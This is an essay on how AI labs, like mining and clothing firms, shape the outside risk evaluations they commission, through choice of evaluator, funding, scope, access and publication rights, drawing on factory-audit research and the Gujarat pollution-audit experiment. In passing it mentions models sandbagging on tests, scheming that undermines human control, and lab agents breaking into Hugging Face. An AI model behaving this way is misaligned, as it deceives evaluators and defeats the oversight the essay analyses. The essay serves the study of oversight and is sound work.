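# Independence problems when AI labs commission their own risk evaluations

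## What a commissioned risk evaluation is, and what independence means

In a commissioned risk evaluation, outsiders study the harm that a company may do, and the company itself has hired them or let them in. Mining firms, clothing brands and technology platforms have used such studies for years. The developers of the most advanced AI models, often called frontier labs, now do something similar: before a release they invite outside groups to test whether the new model could help someone carry out, for example, a biological or a cyber attack. The company under study is the *client*, whether or not it pays, and the outside person or body doing the work is the *evaluator*. (People who inspect factories, accounts or pollution usually go by *auditor*.)

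A company commissions its own risk evaluation because it holds the records, sites and models and has the money to pay for the work. But controlling access and funding also lets it shape the assessment, often without interfering with the findings.

### Three kinds of assessment

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study of how a company's activities affect human rights. Its reference text is the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe what companies of any size should do about harm they cause or are linked to. The principles set a standard of conduct and leave legal liability to national law. Under Principle 18, companies should identify and assess their actual and potential adverse impacts, using "internal and/or independent external human rights expertise" and consulting the people affected. They should do this before a new activity, before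 major decisions such as a product launch, and periodically afterwards. They should then act on what they find (Principle 19) and track whether the response works (Principle 20). Under Principle 21, they should be ready to tell outsiders how they address their impacts, and should report formally where there is a risk of severe harm. The information must be enough for outsiders to judge the response, but must not endanger affected people or staff or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

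"And/or" means the company may do the whole assessment in-house. Principle 21 is about how the company addresses its impacts, and it doesn't require the company to publish the assessment itself. The official commentary's only statement on outside checking is that independent verification can make a company's reporting more credible.

TeachBHR's teaching resource *Human Rights Impact Assessment* explains that most companies lack the expertise to assess their own human rights impacts, so they pay consultants to do it. Natour and Pluess's *Conducting an Effective Human Rights Impact Assessment* describes the work of one such consultancy, BSR, which assesses whole corporations as well as individual countries, sites and products. The client's managers read the assessments first, and may use them to decide whether to enter a market or how to run a site. The Danish Institute for Human Rights (2020)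 urges companies to also publish a detailed report that affected people can use to hold them to account.

A social audit is narrower and more routine than a human rights impact assessment (HRIA). An auditor visits a factory or farm and checks it against a code of labour and safety standards, on matters such as wages, working hours and fire exits. The supplier usually pays for the audit; otherwise the buyer, typically a brand or retailer, does. The buyer uses the report to decide whether to place or keep orders. Oxfam (2025) cites investigations of berry and tuna supply chains as evidence that audits and certifications do not ensure compliance with social standards, and calls for HRIAs as part of a more robust approach. The same companies would usually commission the HRIAs too.

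A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm. Labs run many of these evaluations themselves. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes how outsiders can support a lab's decision in two stages. The lab first determines whether the model crosses a danger threshold in the lab's safety framework. If it does, the lab adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At either stage, an outsider may repeat or review the lab's tests, apply its own methods, or provide expertise the lab lacks.

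OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives examples. The evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio tests virology skills. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of biology experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, and some decline it. The lab's decision-makers read the results before release. Governments, customers and the public mostly get a summary in the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests and safeguards.

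### What "independent" can mean

People call all of these evaluators independent, but they can mean that an evaluator is unbiased, that it appears unbiased, or that its position gives it no incentive to be biased.

Accountants have long distinguished independence of mind from independence in appearance. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international ethics code for accountants, says that an auditor must keep a state of mind free from influence, and that a reasonable and informed outsider must also see the auditor as independent. The term "structural independence" describes the evaluator's position, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the things AI evaluation has yet to achieve.

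The evaluator's position is the only part of independence that people can design. No contract can make an evaluator think honestly, and no outsider can check whether they do. Bias doesn't even require intent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, and that forensic science had to build safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect experts from bias. The appearance of independence is easier to produce, but the accountants' informed outsider would judge it by who hired the evaluator, who pays and who can end the relationship. Those are facts about position, and people can write rules about them. For example, the Bangladesh Accord, a factory-safety programme that brands and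 unions set up, took the choice of inspector away from the factory.

Payment arrangements can leave an evaluator independent in one sense but not in another. OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on an evaluator's results, which removes the most direct incentive to report favourable ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think this is insufficient, because an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. (Several of them work for evaluators, so they know that position first-hand and also have an interest in changing it.) Clients can also produce leniency through whom they rehire. If they keep lenient evaluators and drop strict ones, most of those still in business after a few rounds will be lenient, even if all of them are sincere and none worries about losing work.

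Evaluators depend on their reputations, which gives them an incentive to be rigorous. TeachBHR notes that some consultants build a reputation for rigour to counter accusations of bias. But this incentive works only if outsiders can later discover that a report was wrong, which depends on what information became public. Even an evaluator who takes no money from any lab can miss the same risks as lab staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on social entanglement between the two groups, which share networks and schools of thought about risk.

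### Six decisions, and one evaluation

The client may control six decisions: who does the work and who pays, what the evaluator examines, what evidence the evaluator sees, which findings are made public, when each step happens, and how the company responds. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that AI labs largely control what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays, what is released, and how people interpret it.

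Take an invented case. A lab is about to release a model and wants an outside test for biological misuse.

The lab knows of three groups that could do the evaluation. One of them published a blunt report on the lab's previous model. The lab picks one of the other two and pays it a flat fee that doesn't depend on the result.

*Scope.* The contract covers only whether the model helps a novice grow a known pathogen. It excludes help to trained biologists and a stronger model that the lab uses only internally. Narrow scopes are fairly common. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments focus on the models and cover comparatively little of how the organisation governs its risks.

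Suppose an evaluator's access is limited to sending prompts and reading answers, with the safeguards switched on, and the model refuses a third of the questions. The evaluator cannot tell whether the model doesn't know the answers or is withholding them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide a model's capabilities. A "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, would show which is true, and OpenAI reports having supplied such versions for critical safety questions. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab, may see more, especially if both sides agree on access rights before the review begins, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends.

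*Published findings.* In a hypothetical case, an evaluator writes a thirty-page report that finds no clear benefit to novices but explains that the model's refusals leave it with low confidence in that result. The lab, which has a contractual right to approve publication, removes four pages as confidential. In its system card, the lab gives the evaluation one sentence, stating that outside experts found no significant benefit to novices. Real contracts do include such approval rights. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing and that class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports to check confidentiality and accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review.

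The evaluator received the model six days before launch, and a second round of tests would have needed two more weeks. It published its own report a month after launch. Real schedules vary a lot. Charnock and colleagues found some longer than twenty business days, but Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Response.* An evaluator might recommend retesting the model without safeguards and adding a filter for one class of laboratory protocols. The lab could then add the filter, skip the retest and release on schedule, without anyone outside learning that there were two recommendations. OpenAI did better when outsiders reviewed its methods for the open-weight model gpt-oss. It recorded which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

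In the invented case, a reader of the system card comes away more confident than the evaluator was. This happens even though nobody lied or asked the evaluator to change a number, and the evaluator kept an independent mind throughout.

The lab could also defend each step. Deeper access can leak trade secrets and security details, and longer tests take up staff time and disrupt release schedules. Charnock and colleagues take these problems seriously, though they think safeguards from other industries can probably contain them. So a client's control over a decision is a reason to look at how the client used it, but doesn't by itself show abuse.

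### How far the evidence reaches

The best-known cases don't show how often clients abuse their control over a report. Many businesses carry out impact assessments but often do not publish the findings, according to GlobalNAPs' *Human rights impact assessments*, and the journal article *Human rights impact assessment of business activities* describes public examples as somewhat sparse. The human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) available for study are those that companies chose to publish, plus those that leaked or drew protest, as Meta's assessment of its effects in India did. Known failures come almost entirely from leaks and protests. The missing cases include companies that quietly buried a report and companies that kept a report private but fixed everything in it, so the true rate of abuse could be higher or lower than the known cases suggest.

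Even the visible human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) are hard to aggregate. Götzmann (2020), in *Company commissioned human rights impact assessments can be strengthened*, reports that they differ vastly in approach and standards, and often fall short because of limited time and budgets. A single case can still show how the commissioning company exerts control, including the specific clause or delay involved, but it can't show how often this happens.

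Estimating rates requires many similar assessments. Social audits come closest to providing these, since auditors inspect large numbers of workplaces against similar codes and researchers can compare the reports by who paid or who inspected. Even then, a clean report may be due to a compliant factory or a lenient auditor. Distinguishing the two requires a backcheck, in which a second party repeats the measurement on a random sample. Researchers can go further by randomly assigning auditors or payment terms, so that differences in the reports can't be explained by certain kinds of firms seeking out lenient auditors.

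Much less data is available on AI evaluation than on similar work in other industries. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, each lab negotiated its own confidential contracts with evaluators, and system cards sometimes didn't name the evaluator. Evidence about how often independence problems occur therefore has to come mostly from other industries, and the comparison is imperfect.

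### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An auditor can establish for certain that a fire door is locked, but few findings in AI evaluation are that clear. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for capability tests are lacking, which makes results hard to compare, and that a model's answers vary from run to run and can shift with small changes in the prompt. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. So a repeat test that gives a different result doesn't prove the first result wrong. This makes it harder to detect leniency in an evaluator's choice of method, and a client who disputes a finding will more often have good grounds.

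Some findings are also dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, argues for maximum transparency, with exceptions for sensitive biological or cyber data and for techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. Human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) have a milder version of this problem, since a careless report can expose the people who spoke to the evaluator. In an AI evaluation, the finding itself may be the dangerous part. A flat ban on redaction would therefore be reckless, and the useful question is who decides what to cut.

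Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with lab staff and their contractors, and Brundage and colleagues add that many of the experts hold shares in the labs. Excluding everyone with a tie to a lab might leave too few people to do the work, and assigning evaluators by lot requires a list long enough to draw from. Scarcity might also give evaluators a little leverage, because a lab can't easily replace one of the few groups able to test for a particular danger, though such a group also has few other labs to work for.

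## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A lab that can find only three qualified evaluators still chooses among them. That choice can bias the report even if all three are honest and nobody offers a bribe.

Suppose a lab can choose among three evaluators who would reach different views of a model's danger from the same evidence, some too mild and some too harsh, but right on average. If the lab picked one at random, the report would also be right on average. If the lab knows them well enough to hire the mildest, and their errors follow a bell curve, the report will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too mild. With ten candidates, the figure is 1.54. Having more candidates makes the problem worse, so the scarcity of AI evaluators limits it.

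Contract renewals also favor mild evaluators. In a hypothetical market of fifty mild evaluators and fifty strict ones, clients renew 90% of the mild ones and 60% of the strict ones each year, and the rest close. After five years, about thirty mild evaluators and four strict ones remain, though none has changed how it works. This can happen even if clients aren't looking for leniency. Strict evaluators probably ask for more documents, take longer and argue more about wording, so managers who drop evaluators for being slow will tend to drop more of the strict ones.

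Evaluators can also see who gets hired again, and some will adjust their work accordingly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how this pressure builds without fraud. An evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one lab. Its staff may hold shares in a lab where they used to work, often ones they can't yet sell, or may later take jobs at a lab they evaluated. These pressures remain even when the evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result.

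### Evidence from factory audits

Either the supplier or the buyer may pay for a social audit, so researchers can compare audits paid for by each. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill obtained one of the world's largest auditing firms' records of nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They counted the violations that auditors reported in each audit and looked for what predicted the count.

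Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or less in-house training, and when the team was all male.

The result on returning auditors matters for AI because it doesn't depend on money. Short and colleagues offer two explanations. People tend to recheck what they checked last time, so a returning auditor misses new problems. Returning auditors may also grow friendly with the managers and start to see things their way. Because the finding is about the same person coming back, it is harder to explain by the factory having improved since its last audit.

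These are correlations, though. Buyers might choose to pay for audits at factories they already distrust, in which case buyer-paid audits would find more violations even if every auditor were equally strict. The study also didn't include a backcheck. Because all the auditors worked for one firm, the data can't show whether lenient firms drive out strict ones. The study is better evidence that payment and familiarity affect individual auditors than that the market selects for leniency.

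Other research that Short and colleagues review partly fills the gap. Auditors and inspectors are more lenient with clients who pay them, when they face more competitors, and when they can sell other lucrative services to the firms they check. The evidence on paying clients includes a field experiment in Gujarat, India. The finding on competition is consistent with the calculation above.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), the three researchers' summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that the results support rotating auditors and having someone other than the audited organisation pay them. It also reports that auditors with more audit-specific training found significantly more violations, but auditors with more education did not. The best team is therefore well trained and new to the site. A large auditing firm can put such teams together, but this is harder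 in AI, where most of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier lab have already worked with one.

Who pays is only part of the problem with social audits. Sarosh Kuruvilla's 2021 book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* drew on about 40,000 audits and classed nearly half of them as resting on unreliable or falsified information. This is largely due to what factories show their auditors, so a strict auditor paid by a neutral party would face it too. Audits can miss even simple facts. Short and colleagues recount that in 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard, and within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked emergency exits.

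The AI market also lacks one of the two payers in this comparison, the buyer. A brand that buys shirts has its own reputation to protect and can send its own auditor to the supplier. A frontier lab is in the supplier's position but has no such buyer. When an evaluation is commercially funded, the lab usually pays for it.

### Who funds AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, is the broadest study of evaluators' funding. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to whoever ran it, and then traces those evaluators to their funders. Labs ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, and others ran the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators work with several labs, and some of them get money from labs they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and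 government sources that recur more often than they would by chance.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it misses any evaluation that a lab left out of its system card. Funding can also be concentrated without being biased. A young field with a handful of interested donors would look concentrated even if none of them asked for anything. Concentration does mean that an evaluator who loses one funder has few others to turn to.

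Labs also pay for the development of tests. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that in 2024 Anthropic offered money and access to its experts to outside groups that would build new ways of measuring advanced AI capabilities, including those of its own Claude models. Such funding can be useful, since someone has to build the tests, but it should be disclosed.

The FrontierMath dispute of 2024–25 is the best-known case of late disclosure. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI also had access to most of the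 problems and solutions, although Epoch said there was a verbal agreement not to train on them. Nobody showed that OpenAI broke that agreement, but for a month readers had treated the benchmark as independent of the labs, with no way to know that OpenAI had paid for it.

### What evaluators take from the labs

Evaluators have settled on quite different terms.

METR is a nonprofit that lives on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It does accept free tokens from the labs, in amounts it calls "significant". (Tokens are the units in which labs measure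 and sell the use of their models.)

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AVERI took no compensation for its assessment of DeepMind.

Transluce, another nonprofit, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment tests, which check whether models deceive, manipulate or game their instructions. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable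 grounds for screening people who will read a lab's internal documents, but the approval requirement gives OpenAI a say in which individuals review its tests, as well as which organisation does.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it takes staff with a financial interest in an organisation off that evaluation. These rules limit the relationship to one visible payment, and Apollo doesn't need to please donors. But none of the four rules addresses a contractor's interest in being hired again.

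Apollo is also the closest equivalent in AI to the returning factory auditor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining among other things whether training encourages models to undermine human control. The two organisations had already worked together to stress-test OpenAI's training methods against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That experience makes Apollo better at the job, but it also means Apollo will be examining a programme it has helped to test, among researchers it knows.

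### Evaluators with other business

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, to attack its models in tests, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Accenture has more at stake than a fee, because each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the work directly. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that the lab itself thinks pooled or government money would be better but says neither is available yet.

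Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Accenture and Anthropic have a separate commercial partnership to bring Claude to customers in finance, health and the public sector, so a damaging report on Claude would hurt something that Accenture itself sells. Koivula and Tlaie compare AI evaluation in general to the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

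Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, which a small nonprofit might not be, and it uses Claude so heavily that it has its own reasons to want to know if the model is unsafe. But its evaluators work for a unit whose budget depends partly on this client. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need and said they should hold no equity in the lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Direct funding on this scale seems hard to reconcile with that standard, unless "depend" means only that the evaluator would go out of business without the funding.

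Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has ties to two rival labs. OpenAI named it in November 2026 as one of four embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so a competitor of the client may own part of the evaluator. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. These interests could bias Goodfire's assessment in opposite directions, since a part-owner that competes with OpenAI would gain from a harsh report, while a possible future sale to OpenAI gives Goodfire a reason to be mild.

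Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to outside review. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count less towards public assurance than an evaluation whose main product is a published report.

### Government institutes

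The American and British governments test frontier models through CAISI and the AI Security Institute, respectively. Public budgets fund both institutes, so neither needs fees from labs. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, favours federal support for outside evaluators because there may be too few of them and they may lack resources and independence. It also wants the government to be able to run evaluations itself as a backstop.

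Public funding doesn't guarantee access to models, however. Brundage and colleagues describe the present system as one in which few developers participate, and they do so voluntarily. A publicly funded institute that publishes something unwelcome can't lose a contract, but it might get the next model late or not at all. Its staff will also know their government's AI policies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House would rather the industry found ways to police itself, which is awkward for a federal body that might want to press a lab for more.

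Making evaluation compulsory wouldn't necessarily stop developers from choosing their evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the Illinois law SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain" a third party to audit their compliance, so the developer still hires the auditor.

### Is refusing fees enough?

METR has gone further than most evaluators in turning down money, so it is the best test of whether doing so can make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay is polemical, and at one point accuses Anthropic's chief executive of a malicious lie for comparing METR to a banking regulator. But several of its arguments don't depend on anyone's motives.

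Gyges objects to the free tokens METR receives, pointing out that tokens are the labs' main product and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. The objection is partly unfair, because an evaluator can't test a model without running it, and charging METR for that would be like charging a factory inspector for entry. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. OpenAI counts usage credits as a form of compensation for evaluators, and by that definition METR and AVERI accept compensation, though they refuse cash.

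Access is a bigger problem. METR can examine an unreleased model or a lab's internal records only while the lab allows it, and Gyges stresses that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has the same incentive to please the lab as a paid evaluator that wants its contract renewed. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how this incentive can arise in an ordinary project plan. The six-week pilot is supposed to lead to a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but the two sides haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore be writing up its findings on OpenAI while still negotiating with the company for further access. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI refuses, which gives it some bargaining power.

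The argument about equity is weaker, at least as it applies to METR. Gyges traces money from Coefficient Giving through a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient is a large philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to that company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but concedes that this can't be proved. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the wider pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund the evaluators.

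It isn't clear whether such money would make evaluations more lenient or harsher. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if the company does well. But many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator hoping for their next grant has little reason to reassure them. Judging by what these donors fund, I expect them to influence which dangers evaluators study more than how mildly evaluators report them.

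 That would affect the scope of the work rather than its honesty.

Shares that evaluators hold themselves are a more direct problem, and Apollo's rule on recusal deals with those.

Social ties are the hardest to remove. METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

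People also move between labs and evaluators. Bak-Coleman found that one of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist for that assessment still recorded "No" on employment, because AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covers only concurrent employment with the lab. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. METR did disclose the job talks in its own published disclosures, so readers could take them into account.

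The usual defence of these ties, which Curi attributes to AI companies and safety officials, is that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are the ones who know how to test the models. This fairly explains why the ties exist, and someone who has left a lab may judge that lab more harshly than a stranger would. But the factory audits suggest that familiarity leads people to report fewer problems even when money isn't involved, and refusing fees doesn't address that.

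METR's record gives its supporters a better reply. An evaluator that depends on donations and its reputation has a lot to lose from a whitewash, and METR says independent funding lets it choose its own research directions. It has also published findings that a client wouldn't have wanted. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the lab's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic kept working with METR, and in October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI likewise signed up METR for further work in November, after METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

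Those two cases count against the idea that a critical report ends the relationship. But ending it would have been especially embarrassing in these cases, because METR is well known and both labs had publicly promised to let outside evaluators in. A lab could choose not to invite back a smaller evaluator after a harsh report, and outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

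## A field experiment on assigning and paying auditors

In 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let economists run a randomised test, which the factory-audit studies had lacked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when plants could no longer choose their auditors or set the auditors' pay.

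### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring plants with high pollution potential to get an outside audit every year, in addition to inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

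The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so Gujarat already had accreditation and rotation of auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems across industries, found an accreditation scheme in every case where the audited party picks and pays its auditor.

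Nobody involved thought the system worked. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry went to court to get the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

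### The reformed system

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditors from a central pool raised for the study, so no plant paid its own auditor. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

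The experiment also included backchecks. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots with the same methods. Auditors knew the probability of a backcheck but not which readings the colleges would check. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

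In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. They ranked auditors by the gap between their readings and the backchecks, averaged across pollutants. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What the backchecks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of these plants, and above the limit at 7%. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

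The bunching apparently arose because auditors wrote down a number just under the limit whatever the plant was emitting, which was cheaper than measuring. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the backchecks would have bunched in the same place, but they did not. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported.

Across all eight pollutants in the comparison, the backchecks found 55.7% of readings within the limit under the old rules, while the auditors reported 84.5%. The reforms closed most of that gap:

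| Difference between audits and backchecks | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra readings reported just under the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80% but didn't disappear. For airborne particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

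Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. So the reforms didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The same firms reported differently depending on who assigned them, who paid them and who might check their work. This strongly supports treating independence as a matter of an auditor's position, since a test of character would have rated each firm the same under both systems.

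Plants also responded to the reform by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants, including some that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, gives the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

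The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, because the regulator mostly penalised extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where a penalty was likely, but seem to have had little effect elsewhere.

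### Why a false report paid

Duflo and colleagues explain the old system through the auditor's incentives. An inequality can express the main part of the argument. A false report pays when

F > qL + b

where F is the future business that the false report protects, q is the chance of being caught, L is the loss if caught, and b is the accuracy bonus that an honest auditor could expect.

In a hypothetical case, a false report protects 10,000 of future business, and the auditor, who gets no bonus, has a 5% chance of being caught and losing 50,000. The expected cost of lying is 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500, so lying is worth 7,500 more than honesty.

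If someone else assigns the auditor, pleasing the plant brings in no more work, so F falls to nearly zero and the same 5% risk of detection is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the plant still chooses the auditor, more frequent checks can have the same effect, but only once q passes 20%. At 30%, the expected cost of lying is 15,000. A bonus could also make honesty the better choice, but with q still at 5% it would have to exceed 7,500.

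The inequality leaves out two other gains from lying, which makes random assignment look sufficient on its own. One is the money an auditor saves by not doing the work. The researchers estimated that travel, sampling and laboratory analysis in Gujarat cost about 26,000 rupees per audit. In the illustrative case, an auditor who saves 4,000 by inventing readings gains more than the 2,500 risk, even with F at zero. The other gain is a bribe, which a plant can offer even to a randomly assigned auditor.

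Backchecks address both problems because they make inventing numbers riskier, which raises the bribe an auditor would demand. But if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and occasional checks might not outweigh that benefit. A fixed fee that didn't cover the cost of sampling would push even a randomly assigned auditor towards inventing numbers. This is why Duflo and colleagues describe the measures as complementary.

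### What a bundle can't separate

The 80% figure measures the combined effect of the whole package. The colleges did not check plants still under the old rules until the last season of the second year, when the accuracy bonus was already in force, so nobody knows how far false reports had fallen before the bonus. The sample was too small to test each part of the package separately.

The timing gives some hints about which changes mattered. Auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution from the start of 2009, before any bonus existed, so the other changes probably had some effect on their own. Their reported readings then fell gradually, as expected if plants were cleaning up, and jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues take the jump as evidence that paying for accuracy helped. It may have, but at about the same time the researchers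 had shown each auditor how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, which could also have had an effect.

Backchecks also seem to have improved accuracy. Auditors whose clients had recently had a backcheck became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

Higher pay alone does not explain the result well. The reformed fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, an increase smaller than the estimated cost of doing the work properly. Firms working in both systems also had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting. An auditor who did not fear being checked could have kept the extra money without doing better work.

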